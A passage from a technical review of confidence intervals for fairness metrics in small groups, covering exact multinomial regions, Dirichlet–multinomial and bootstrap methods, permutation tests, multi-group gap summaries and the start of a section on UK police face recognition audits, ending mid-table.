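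They leave differences between two F1 scores to future work. For separate groups of people, Newcombe's method of combining two intervals is a reasonable choice because it needs only independent estimates and a good interval for each. Group A's F1 is 0.71, with a Wilson indirect interval of 0.61 to 0.78. The gap between the groups is −0.07, and combining their intervals gives it limits of −0.34 and +0.14.

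The shortcut works because F1 ignores true negatives and depends on false positives and false negatives only through their sum. The Matthews coefficient depends on true negatives and on how the errors split between the two kinds, so it has no such shortcut.

### Exact regions for all the cells

A more general approach finds every set of cell probabilities that is compatible with the data and then looks at the metric's values over that set. Chafaï and Concordet (2008), in *Confidence regions for the multinomial parameter with small sample size*, propose a region that works for any number of cells. For group B, an analyst would build it and read off an interval as follows:

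1. Choose a candidate set of four cell probabilities.
2. Calculate the probability of every possible table under that candidate. With 40 cases there are 12,341 tables.
3. Go through the tables from the most to the least probable, and keep them until their probabilities add up to at least 95%.
4. Keep the candidate if the observed table is among those kept.
5. Repeat for candidates spread finely over all possible probabilities, and calculate F1 for each one that remains.
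6. Report the smallest and largest F1.

The true cell probabilities are among the candidates. The procedure drops them only if the observed table falls outside the 95% set built from them, which happens in at most 5% of samples. When they remain, the true F1 lies between the smallest and largest F1 values of the remaining candidates. The interval therefore has at least 95% coverage at any sample size, provided the search finds those two extremes.

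The resulting interval is wide because the region must give valid intervals for every possible metric at once. In large samples the region approaches a three-dimensional ellipsoid, since the four probabilities sum to one and only three can vary freely. The smallest and largest values of a smooth metric then lie about 2.80 standard errors from the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. This makes the interval 43% wider and raises its coverage for a single metric to about 99.5%. For group B's F1, the interval would be roughly 0.27 to 0.99. Merging cells narrows the interval when the metric allows it. F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike, so they can share a cell, and the multiplier for the remaining three cells falls to 2.45.

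The extra width lets an auditor choose a metric after seeing the data without losing the coverage guarantee. In at least 95% of samples, the intervals for F1, precision, the Matthews coefficient and any other metric computed from the same region all contain their true values.

Chafaï and Concordet illustrate the region with ten samples of *E. coli*. An antibiotic stopped eight, partly worked on two and failed on none, but the region still includes resistance rates of up to 30%. In another example, 3 of 11 female and 10 of 15 male students smoke. The usual large-sample test gives a p-value of 0.047, but the region includes probabilities under which sex and smoking are unrelated.

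They use the same region to get a 95% interval of 0.024 to 1.712 for the odds ratio. They compare it with an interval of 0.187 to 2.625 from Fisher's exact test and suggest that their method is less conservative. The comparison looks wrong, because the lower limit of the reported Fisher interval is almost exactly the observed odds ratio, 0.1875. Inverting Fisher's test with 2.5% in each tail gives about 0.02 to 1.32, which is narrower than the interval from the region, as expected for a method that targets a single quantity.

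### Exact intervals aimed at one metric

*Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (Sachs, Gabriel and Fay, 2024) tests candidate values of the metric itself. Suppose the candidate for group B's F1 is 0.30. The method finds the largest probability of observing an F1 of 0.63 or more under any cell probabilities with a true F1 of 0.30 or less. If that probability is below 2.5%, 0.30 is too low to be in the interval. A similar test sets the upper limit. This extends the worst-case search behind the Chan–Zhang interval to several groups and to any continuous function of multinomial probabilities, including functions with corners.

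The exact calculation is usually infeasible, so Sachs and colleagues search for the worst case by trying random cell probabilities. A random search can miss the worst case but never exceed it, so the p-value is slightly too small and the interval slightly too narrow. The strict guarantee holds only in the limit, as the number of tries grows. Coverage was between 94.8% and 99.2% in 19 simulated settings, none of which involved a fairness metric.

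Computing time limits the method to small datasets. The method's R package, xactonomial, handles about 60 cases in total in a reasonable time. Comparing F1 between groups A and B would involve about 17 billion pairs of tables. The method is practical when both groups are very small, but fairness audits usually compare a small group with a large one.

The search also has trouble with the hypothesis of perfect equality. If a score is the largest difference between two groups' cell probabilities, it is zero only when the groups match exactly, which randomly chosen probabilities never do. Sachs and colleagues therefore draw one set of probabilities and use it for both groups. They say that sampling for other exact values of the score is not straightforward.

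### The Dirichlet–multinomial method

The Bayesian approach avoids the search altogether. The Dirichlet distribution is the extension of the beta distribution to several probabilities that sum to one. As with the beta prior for a single rate, its parameters act like imaginary cases, one number for each cell. The flat prior has a parameter of one in every cell. For group B the steps are:

1. Add the prior parameters to the observed counts, which gives 7 true positives, 5 false negatives, 4 false positives and 28 true negatives.
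2. Draw four random numbers from gamma distributions with these values as their shape parameters, and divide each number by the total of the four. The result is one draw of the cell probabilities from the posterior distribution.
3. Calculate the metric from the drawn probabilities.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as the 95% credible interval.

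To compare two groups, the analyst draws from each group's posterior separately and subtracts the resulting metric values. The method works for any metric, including those that are not differentiable everywhere, and takes a few lines of code.

The simulation is unnecessary for F1 because F* follows a Beta(7, 9) distribution under this posterior, and its quantiles convert to an interval of 0.35 to 0.81 for F1. A flat prior on the four cells is also flat for the true positive rate, but it is Beta(1, 2) for F*, which gives a prior probability of only 11% that F1 exceeds 0.8. This pulls the interval down for a good classifier. With 13 relevant cases and a true F1 of 0.947, the interval's coverage is only 87%.

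Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals had close to nominal coverage for F1, but they drew the true cell probabilities from the same flat prior, so their result again shows only average coverage over that prior.

### A test that switches methods by group size

Ferrara and colleagues combine the large-sample and Bayesian approaches in a procedure for selection rate gaps. The procedure uses the Wald interval if each of the four cells formed by group membership and decision contains at least 30 people. Otherwise, it uses the Dirichlet–multinomial interval with a flat prior. It reports a violation when the interval excludes zero.

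Both intervals already existed for this metric. The paper's delta-method variance reduces to the textbook formula for the difference between two independent proportions. Under a flat Dirichlet prior, the two groups' selection rates have independent beta posteriors, so the credible interval is the same as one from two separate flat-prior analyses. The procedure adds a rule for choosing between the methods, along with the charts described earlier of the smallest group that can show a disparity.

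Ferrara and colleagues tested the procedure on four datasets: census incomes, COMPAS risk scores, German credit and the grades of Portuguese secondary school students. For each dataset, they made 20 random splits into training and test data, trained a classifier for each split and examined subgroups defined by one, two or three characteristics. They compared the results with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 0.1. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half the splits, while the new procedure gave the same result in all of them. Consistency is an advantage, but a test with little power will also consistently find nothing in a small group.

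To justify the threshold of 30, the paper counts the violations found in the census data across all splits and subgroups. A threshold of one person per cell gives 1,159 violations, and a threshold of five gives 1,118. Every threshold tried from 10 to 1,000 gives between 1,096 and 1,098, so the two methods reach nearly the same total once each cell has at least ten people. This does not show that either method is right, because nobody knows the true gaps in these data.

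The intervals for four census subgroups are the most informative results. The table includes two versions of an alternative prior, described below, which uses the training data and has strength λ.

| Subgroup | Size | Wald | Flat prior | Training prior, λ = 0.5 | Training prior, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, "other" race | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 | −0.240 to 0.014 | −0.195 to 0.000 |
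| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 | −0.196 to 0.048 | −0.156 to 0.011 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 | −0.179 to −0.121 | −0.176 to −0.128 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 | −0.138 to −0.114 | −0.139 to −0.113 |

The classifier selected neither of the two girls, so the estimated variance of their selection rate is zero. This makes the Wald interval far too narrow, and it would establish discrimination on the evidence of two people. The flat-prior interval is better because it is much wider and includes zero. The switch would also apply the flat-prior interval to the group of 210 women, since the classifier selected only about ten of them.

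### Whether the credible intervals are calibrated

In their abstract, Ferrara and colleagues describe their credible intervals as "calibrated for any sample size". Like the flat-prior interval for a single rate, these intervals are calibrated only on average over true values drawn from the prior. Coverage at the one true gap in a given audit may be much higher or lower.

For the group of two, the flat-prior interval starts at −0.190 and so excludes the observed gap of about −0.198, the midpoint of the Wald interval. As with a single rate after zero events, the equal-tailed interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, which includes a selection rate of zero. If the classifier never predicts a high income for girls under 18, which is quite plausible, the interval will miss the true gap in every sample.

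The prior even reverses the direction of the estimate. It adds one imaginary selection and one imaginary rejection to the two real rejections, so the posterior mean of the girls' selection rate is 25%, higher than the rate of about 20% for everyone else. For small groups the procedure reports the posterior mean, so it would put the gap at about +0.05 although neither girl was selected.

Coverage at fixed selection rates is easy to calculate exactly if one treats the rate for the thousands of other people as known. These are the results for the flat-prior interval:

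| True selection rate in the group | Coverage, group of 2 | Coverage, group of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 94% |
| 5% | 90% | 88% |
| 9% | 83% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |

Coverage is below 95% at both sizes for a census group with a true rate of 5%. Ferrara and colleagues plot posterior distributions for synthetic groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,025 people and show that the Bayesian and Wald intervals converge. They did not simulate coverage, and the plots cannot show how often either interval contains the true gap.

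An exact interval for the two girls, again treating the other rate as known, would run from −0.20 to +0.64. It includes the observed gap and has guaranteed coverage, but it is so wide that we learn almost nothing from it about how the classifier treats this group.

### How much the prior matters

The alternative prior takes its proportions from the training data, and λ controls how many imaginary cases it adds. For the two girls, the choice of prior affects the result far more than the data do. Changing only the prior could take an auditor from a very uncertain result to the threshold for reporting a violation, as the upper limit falls from 0.488 with the flat prior to 0.014 with λ = 0.5 and 0.000 with λ = 5.

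Ferrara and colleagues suggest that modest priors of this kind can stabilize the results without overconfidence. But they base the prior on the training labels, which record who had a high income, while the audit concerns the gap in whom the classifier selects. A classifier may narrow or widen the differences in its training data, so using this prior assumes part of the answer.

They also describe the intervals for the larger groups as nearly identical. But for the 1,522 Black people, the training prior with λ = 0.5 gives an interval 0.024 wide, compared with 0.033 for Wald, and moves the upper limit from −0.097 to −0.114. The disadvantage is clear with every version, so the conclusion does not change. Still, an effect this large in a group of more than 1,500 is hard to reconcile with a prior whose influence is supposed to fade as data accumulate.

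An auditor who uses the Dirichlet–multinomial method for a group as small as two or twelve should choose the prior before seeing the results and also report the interval under at least one other prior. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the counts are too small to support a conclusion.

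## Bootstrap and permutation methods in fairness audits

The bootstrap calculates an interval by simulation, using the audit's own data in place of the population. It needs no formula for the standard error, so auditors can apply it to F1, to the largest gap among many groups or to any other metric they can program. The percentile bootstrap, its simplest version, has four steps:

1. Draw n cases at random, with replacement, from the n cases in the sample. Some cases will appear several times and others not at all.
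2. Calculate the metric on this resample.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as the limits of the 95% interval.

For a gap, the auditor resamples each group separately and subtracts one group's rate from the other's in step 2.

### A sample with no events

The simulation is unnecessary for a single rate. If x of n cases are successes, the number of successes in a resample follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability x/n, so the limits are quantiles of that distribution divided by n. For group B's six hits out of ten, the limits are 0.30 and 0.90, the same as the Wald limits.

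If a tool selects none of 12 applicants, every bootstrap resample is also 0 of 12, so the interval is 0 to 0 no matter how many resamples are drawn. In the earlier comparison with a large group, where 40 of 200 were selected, the percentile interval for the gap in selection rates is about −0.255 to −0.145. This is nearly the same as the Wald interval, and it gives the same false impression that the data prove a disparity.

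The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution, but like the Wald interval, it uses the observed rate to estimate how much the rate varies. This causes most of the Wald interval's shortfall in coverage. With a true rate of 0.95 and 20 cases, the exact coverage of the bootstrap percentile interval is 63.9%, the same as the Wald interval's.

### Resamples with empty denominators

If an auditor resamples a whole group, the number of actual positives varies between resamples. In a group of 200 with four positives, 1.8% of resamples contain none, so their true positive rate is undefined. With two positives the share is 13%, and with one it is 37%.

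Programs often drop resamples in which the metric is undefined. For a true positive rate, these are the resamples with no positives. The rates in the remaining resamples still average to the observed rate, but the interval ignores the possibility of an audit with no positives. If the group has only one positive and the model classifies it correctly, every remaining resample has a true positive rate of 1, so the interval is 1 to 1 even though it is based on one person.

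For F1, dropping resamples can also shift the interval. Suppose a sample of 30 has two true positives, one false negative, one false positive and 26 true negatives, so F1 is 0.67. About 13% of resamples contain no true positives. The formula 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) gives zero for nearly all of these, and the 95% interval is 0 to 1. Software that calculates F1 from precision and the true positive rate divides by zero in the same resamples. If it drops them, it removes the lowest F1 values, and the interval becomes 0.33 to 1.

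A stratified bootstrap divides the data into strata and resamples each one separately, which can prevent a metric's denominator from reaching zero. For a true positive rate, the auditor resamples only the group's actual positives, so their number stays constant. The strata must suit the metric. In a random sample, fixing the number of positives would understate the uncertainty in a selection rate, because part of that uncertainty comes from sampling variation in prevalence. Stratifying does not help when the sample contains no events.

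### The BCa and pseudo-count versions

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval changes which quantiles serve as limits. For the lower limit it replaces 2.5% with

$$\Phi\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.96)}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The upper limit uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. The bias correction z<sub>0</sub> depends on the share of resampled values below the original estimate. The acceleration a measures skewness by recalculating the metric with each case left out in turn. If both are zero, the formula returns 2.5%.

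When the observed rate is 0 of 12, no resampled rate lies below it, so the BCa bootstrap's bias correction, z<sub>0</sub>, is minus infinity. The acceleration is zero divided by zero. Even if both had usable values, the interval would run from zero to zero, because every resampled rate is zero.

Kylie Anglin's *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* proposes adding imaginary cases before resampling. For a rate, the analyst adds one success and one failure and draws n + 2 cases each time. An observed 0 of 12 becomes 1 of 14, and the interval is 0 to 0.21, compared with an exact interval of 0 to 0.26. For the hiring gap, adding two cases to each group gives an interval of about −0.25 to +0.04, which includes zero. For F1, the analyst adds one case to each cell of the confusion matrix and draws n + 4.

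### Anglin's simulations

Anglin tested these methods under conditions common in text classification, where samples are small, accuracy is high and the category of interest is rare. The first simulation covered six true rates from 0.5 to 0.95 and sample sizes from 10 to 250, with 2,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval. It excluded any resample without a positive case.

With a true rate of 0.95 and 20 cases, the Wald and percentile bootstrap intervals both had an estimated coverage of 66%. With 10 cases, coverage fell to 40.1% for Wald and 38.1% for the percentile bootstrap. When the percentile interval missed the true rate, it was usually too optimistic, with its lower limit above the true rate. The BCa interval was better but still unreliable below about 50 cases at a true rate of 0.9, and below about 75 at 0.95. Adding one success and one failure raised coverage to about 95% or more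 throughout, with intervals no wider than BCa's.

The simulation for F1 set prevalence at 10% and combined six values of precision with six values of the true positive rate, all between 0.5 and 0.95. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each combination at each of many sample sizes from 30 to 500. With 30 to 100 cases, the percentile interval's coverage rarely reached 90%, a larger shortfall than with 100 to 300 cases. A sample of 30 contains only three positives on average, and about 4% of such samples contain none. With one imaginary case added to each cell, coverage was almost always about 95% or higher.

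For independent cases, Anglin still prefers the Agresti–Coull interval for ordinary rates, because it performs about as well as the bootstrap and needs no simulation. The modified bootstrap needs only slightly fewer cases. To estimate a true positive rate of 0.90 to within ±0.05, it needs 138 positives, compared with 145 for Agresti–Coull. At 10% prevalence, either method requires roughly 1,400 labelled cases per group.

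### Whether a pseudo-count is a prior

Adding one success and one failure has nearly the same effect as a flat prior. The resampled rates average p̃ = (x + 1)/(n + 2), which is also the posterior mean under that prior. Their variance is p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 2), while the posterior variance is p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + 3).

The two distributions differ mainly in shape. The posterior is about twice as skewed, so it extends further from an observed rate near zero or one. For 0 of 12, the posterior's 95% interval is 0.002 to 0.247, compared with 0 to 0.21 for the modified bootstrap. An analyst who uses pseudo-counts doesn't have to interpret the result as a probability statement about the true rate, but must justify the added cases as they would a prior.

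When Anglin added two successes and two failures instead of one of each, coverage at true rates of 0.9 and 0.95 sometimes fell to 25% in samples of fewer than 50. An exact calculation for the procedure as the paper defines it gives a minimum of about 82%, so the reported 25% may come from an error in the code or the plot. Either way, the extra cases can make the interval too low for a good classifier.

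Adding one imaginary case to each cell also pulls F1 towards 0.5. The simulations include no classifier with an F1 below 0.5, so they don't show whether the method works for a group on which the classifier performs very badly.

Pseudo-counts, like the half selections added for a ratio, can distort a comparison between groups, so the auditor should also report the unadjusted gap. If the true positive rate is 9/10 in a small group and 900/1,000 in a large one, the unadjusted gap is zero, but the adjusted rates are 0.833 and 0.899.

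### Bootstrap intervals in published work

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates six ways of adjusting a model that predicts whether students at an Ontario college will complete their programs. The test set has 42,138 records, but only 42 belong to students in the "unknown gender" category, which combines non-binary students with those whose gender is missing. The paper gives percentile intervals for this group, based on 5,000 resamples.

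The reported true positive rate of 0.667 fits 12 of 18 students, the false positive rate of 0.125 fits 3 of 24, and the selection rate of 0.357 fits 15 of 42. The group therefore has 18 students who succeeded and 24 who did not, and these counts are enough to compute exact intervals for comparison.

| Result for the group of 42 | Count | Percentile bootstrap | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, calibrated model | 12/18 | 0.43 to 0.88 | 0.41 to 0.87 |
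| True positive rate, after bias-score adjustment | 18/18 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| False positive rate, base model | 3/24 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

The first row shows that the bootstrap can work well enough with 18 cases when the rate is moderate. In the second row, all 18 predictions are correct and the bootstrap interval shows no uncertainty, although the data are compatible with a model that misses almost a fifth of successful students. McConvey and colleagues do not treat the perfect score as a success, pointing out that the adjustment labelled most of the group as likely to succeed, including 16 of the 24 students who did not succeed.

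Their main finding about the group still holds after the recalculation. Under three of the six methods, the group's true positive rate was 12/18 or 13/18, and its interval lay below those for men and women. The upper limits of the exact intervals for those rates are 0.87 and 0.90, below the men's rates of 0.93 to 0.95.

*Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2025) studied how group size affects measured gaps in educational models. It simulated classifiers that flip each true label with the same probability in both groups, so any gap in error rates is due to chance. In one condition, 30% of cases were positive, the error rate was 10%, and the groups had 10 and 990 members. Over 100 runs, the middle 90% of gaps in false positive rate ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. The group of ten has about seven negatives, so one false positive raises its false positive rate by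 about 0.14.

At 5% prevalence, the corresponding range for the false negative rate gap was −0.12 to 0.90. One would expect these limits when comparing a group with a single positive, whose false negative rate must be 0 or 1, with a large group whose rate is about 0.10.

The 2025 study concluded that prevalence and error rate had little effect on how much the gap varied. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) revised that conclusion in an extended version, *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, after adding AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. With ten people in the small group and an AUC of 0.6, the middle 90% of AUC gaps ranged from −0.56 to 0.40 at 10% prevalence, but only from −0.23 to 0.29 at 40%.

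Both versions recommend the bootstrap when an auditor cannot collect more data. The bootstrap is a sound way to show that an estimate is uncertain, but it fails for the smallest groups in their simulations. A group with seven negatives and no false positives gets a percentile interval of 0 to 0. For gaps between two proportions, both versions recommend Newcombe's method, which does not have this problem.

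Their example with real data compares 2,381 women with 1,249 men, so it tests neither method on a small group. It does illustrate the common mistake of drawing resamples larger than the test set, which makes the interval too narrow. The model's test set was 30% of the data, or about 1,090 students, but each resample for the AUC gap had 3,630, the size of the full dataset. The 95% BCa interval was −0.004 to 0.069. A standard large-sample formula for a test set of 1,090 gives about −0.03 to 0.10, almost twice as wide. Resamples should be as large as the data on which the auditor measures the metric.

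*fairmetrics* (Smith, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents an R package that reports 95% intervals for gaps and ratios, but does not explain how the package computes them. In its example, on deaths among intensive care patients, the intervals for gaps are symmetric around the estimates. Those for ratios are nearly symmetric on the log scale, such as the interval of 1.40 to 5.08 for a false positive rate ratio of 2.67. This pattern suggests normal approximations, possibly with bootstrap standard errors. An auditor whose data include zero counts should check the code before relying on these intervals.

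### Permutation tests

An auditor can use a permutation test to estimate how large a gap would arise if group membership were unrelated to the outcome. The auditor keeps every person's label and prediction, shuffles the group memberships, and recalculates the gap. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of gaps at least as large as the observed one, counting the observed arrangement as one of the shuffles.

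If the data in both groups come from the same distribution, every assignment of people to groups is equally likely, so a permutation test's false alarm rate is at most the chosen level at any sample size. For selection rates, shuffling the group labels keeps the group sizes and the total number of selections fixed, so a permutation test that uses every possible assignment is the same as Fisher's exact test.

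For a true positive rate, the auditor should shuffle group labels only among the actual positives. Shuffling them among everyone also tests whether the groups have the same prevalence. If they don't, the test may compare a group that has few positives with shuffled groups that have many more, which is the error described earlier for the MATCH test.

Constructing a confidence interval from a permutation test requires testing every candidate gap, but shuffling group labels only simulates a true gap of zero. With a continuous measurement, an analyst could test a gap of 0.10 by subtracting 0.10 from every value in one group before shuffling. This doesn't work for yes-or-no outcomes, because subtracting 0.10 from a 0 or 1 doesn't produce a valid outcome. For these outcomes, testing a gap of 0.10 requires a model of the two underlying rates, which reintroduces the nuisance parameter.

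Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, try to extend shuffling to nonzero gaps. Their "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the observed metric exceeds the shuffled one by more than an acceptable limit δ. If the u-value is small, they conclude that unfairness is within the limit. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the model, but the test does not hold its error rate at the nominal level.

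In the simplest case, with two groups and an absolute gap, the u-value is below 5% whenever the observed gap is less than δ plus the 5% quantile of the shuffled gaps, which is a small positive number. If the true gap is exactly δ and δ is larger than the standard error, the observed gap passes this test about half the time. A valid 5% test would require the observed gap to be at least about 1.6 standard errors below δ.

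### Repeated cases from one person or template

All of these methods assume independent cases unless the auditor changes what gets resampled or shuffled. If a classifier works better on some people's writing than on others', ten texts from one person provide less information than ten texts from ten people. The design effect measures the loss as the actual variance divided by the variance with independent cases. With m cases per person, it is approximately

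$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(m-1)$$

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between people. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Wang's example uses ten prompt templates with 100 names each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, and the 1,000 cases carry about as much information as 92 independent ones. If the result depends only on the template, they carry as much as ten. Clustering matters much less for the 43 diabetes encounters from 38 patients, where the design effect is only about 1.07 even if ρ is 0.5.

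An auditor can put the effective sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. With few people, the data contain little information about the variance between them, so the auditor must first multiply the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding quantile of Student's t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of people. For planning, Anglin shows that with 400 texts, ρ at 0.1 and a rate of 0.90, the interval extends 0.043 on either side if each person contributes ten texts, but 0.093 if each contributes 50.

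The cluster bootstrap draws people instead of cases and keeps all the cases of each person drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap draws people, then draws with replacement from each person's cases. Both have versions that add an imaginary person with one success and one failure.

To compare these methods, Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and an average rate of 0.90, with ρ at about 0.11. Samples contained 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each. With 30 texts each, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. These were the results for 20 people:

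| Method, 20 people with about 30 texts each | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti–Coull, effective sample size and t correction | 94.7% |
| Cluster bootstrap with imaginary person | 91.7% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap with imaginary person | 94.7% |

With about three texts per person, both modified bootstraps had coverage of around 95%, and the hierarchical intervals were wider. With 30 texts per person, the hierarchical method did well partly because two errors offset each other. Resampling only 20 people understates the variation between them, while resampling the texts counts the variation within each person a second time. With three texts per person, the second error is larger and makes the interval too wide. Anglin recommends the cluster version when there are few texts per person, and the hierarchical version or the corrected formula when there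 are many. The comparison used only one average rate and one level of correlation.

When both groups share the same templates, as when an auditor changes only the names, the bootstrap should resample whole templates, keeping the cases from both groups together. A difficult template then lowers both groups' rates, so much of its effect cancels in the gap. Treating the groups as independent could make the interval for the gap too wide. In a permutation test where the same person can have several records, the auditor should shuffle group labels across people, not across individual records.

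### The largest gap over many groups

Audits that compare many groups often report a single summary, such as the highest rate minus the lowest. Chance inflates this difference. Suppose ten groups have 20 actual positives each, and the classifier's true positive rate is 0.80 in all of them. The expected difference between the highest and lowest measured rates is 0.27, although the true difference is zero.

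Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, call summaries of disparities across groups meta-metrics and show that the common ones overstate disparities on average. In the census income data, some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band have only one. A group of one has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, so a few such groups can raise the largest accuracy gap between groups to 1, the highest possible value.

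For the variance of the rates across K groups, there is an exact expression for the inflation. If μ<sub>k</sub> is group k's true rate, Y<sub>k</sub> its measured rate and σ<sub>k</sub>² the sampling variance of Y<sub>k</sub>, then

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Subtracting an estimate of the last term removes the bias. The result can be negative, so the *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) follows the convention of setting negative values to zero. This brings back some upward bias when the true rates are equal, because it raises the negative estimates and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

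Bootstrapping the summary adds sampling noise a second time, because the resampled rates vary around measured rates that already vary around the true ones. In the ten-group example, the difference between the highest and lowest resampled rates therefore averages about 0.38. A percentile interval would almost never include the true difference of zero, because including zero requires at least 2.5% of resamples to have the same rate in all ten groups.

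Lum and colleagues propose a "double-corrected" variance estimator to remove both layers of noise, and it had close to nominal coverage in their simulations. In the census data, the usual summaries indicated significant disparities, but the corrected one did not. Lum and colleagues also warn against dropping small groups to avoid the problem, since this excludes people who may already be marginalised.

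When the true gap is zero, larger samples do not fully correct the ordinary bootstrap's errors. With two groups, the measured absolute gap is approximately |Z|/√n, where Z is a normal variable with mean zero. The resampled gap is approximately |Z + Z*|/√n, where Z* is the noise from resampling. The contributions of Z and Z* shrink at the same rate as n grows, so the bootstrap distribution still depends on the chance error in the original sample.

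Wastvedt and colleagues therefore use a rescaled bootstrap with resamples of m cases, where m grows more slowly than the sample size n, so that the original error becomes small relative to the resampling noise. Their study of a COVID-19 risk model draws resamples of about 1,030 from 3,519 patients. In their simulations with little unfairness, only one of three intervals built this way had close to nominal coverage at the smaller sample sizes, which started at 1,000. The method is poorly suited to tiny groups. A group of 12 among the 3,519 patients would typically have only three or four members in a resample of 1,030. In the COVID-19 study, one group of younger Black patients got no interval for its false negative rate because its resamples did not vary.

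Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate confidence limits that hold for all groups at once. The ordinary bootstrap fails for the largest error over many groups because that error mostly comes from the smallest groups, whose estimated rates may be far from the truth even when the whole dataset is large. Their method reduces the influence of small groups by multiplying each group's resampled error by the group's share of the original data and its share of the resample. It then divides by a scaling factor, takes the largest value over all groups, and sets the limits using the 95% quantile of these largest values over many resamples.

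The scaling factor depends on a threshold share p*, which is 1% in one example. With the recommended setting, interval width for groups above the threshold is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share, as with Wald intervals. For a smaller group with share s, the width is also multiplied by (p*/s)<sup>3/2</sup>. With a 1% threshold, this multiplier is about 32 for a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, so the group's interval will usually be too wide to be useful. The guarantee also holds only in large samples.

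Cherian and Candès flag groups using a less strict standard, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. They applied it to COMPAS risk scores for 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The audit flagged groups whose false positive rates were at least five percentage points above average and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%.

For a modest number of small groups, an auditor can avoid resampling by combining exact intervals with the Bonferroni correction. With ten groups, each gets a 99.5% Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper limit for the largest true gap is the highest of the ten upper limits minus the lowest of the ten lower limits. The lower limit for the gap is the highest lower limit minus the lowest upper limit, or zero if that is negative. If the measured rates range from 13/20 to 19/20, the interval for the gap is 0 to 0.68. This method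 has at least 95% coverage at any sample size, including when all ten true rates are equal.

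## Small error counts in UK police face recognition audits

Between 2023 and 2026, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, published tests of four face recognition systems that UK police use or may use. At the settings police prefer, false matches are so rare that a comparison of ethnic groups can depend on a few people. Police forces and the Home Office (the interior ministry) have still relied on the results to choose software and settings and to reassure the public about bias.

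### How the tests counted false matches

A search compares one face with a list of stored photographs and returns a match if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. If the person is not on the list, the search is called non-mated and any match is false. The false positive identification rate, or FPIR, for a list of N images and a threshold T is

$$\mathrm{FPIR}(N,T)=\frac{\text{non-mated searches that return a match above } T}{\text{all non-mated searches}}$$

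A higher match threshold reduces false matches but also misses some true ones. A longer list of images creates more chances of error. If each comparison independently has a small probability f of a false match, a search against N images has a probability of 1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup> of producing at least one. This is about Nf when Nf is small, so a list ten times as long gives about ten times the false match rate per search.

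*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace V4, the software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, against 178,000 custody photographs to provoke errors. It then divided the false match rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000. At a threshold of 0.60, there were 12 false matches in about 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.30%, or 0.017% (1 in 6,000) after the division. Dividing adds no information, so the estimate is still based on only 12 events. Its exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 1 in 11,500 to 1 in 3,400, even if every pass is independent.

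All four tests used the same volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies plus some police cadets. In 2022 they each walked past cameras about ten times during five police deployments in London and Cardiff, and posed for photographs. The 2023 study had 98 Asian, 111 Black and 170 white subjects. The later tests reused the recordings and photographs, with 168 white subjects and the other two groups unchanged.

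| Test | Material | Non-mated searches | Threshold | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, 2023 | live video | about 4,000 | 0.60 | 12, from 7 people |
| Cognitec, October 2025 | photographs | 3,914 | 0.80 | roughly 105 |
| Idemia, October 2025 | photographs | 3,914 | 3052 to 3981 | 0 |
| Corsight, March 2026 | live video | 3,988 | 55 | 7, from 3 people |

Each company has its own scoring scale, so the thresholds are not comparable. The Cognitec count is an estimate from the published rate of 2.7%.

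None of the reports gives a confidence interval. The three later ones calculate each person's false match rate, average these rates within a group, and publish standard errors. They compare two groups with Welch's t-test, which allows unequal variances, and three or more with analysis of variance. Averaging by person sensibly allows for repeated passes, but both tests assume that the averages are roughly normal, which is doubtful when nearly everyone's rate is zero.

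### Seven people in the 2023 study

Mansfield published the number of people with at least one false match at each threshold. The second row for 0.60 uses looser face detection settings, which let the software examine more faces.

| Threshold | Asian (98) | Black (111) | White (170) | All | Of whom aged 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
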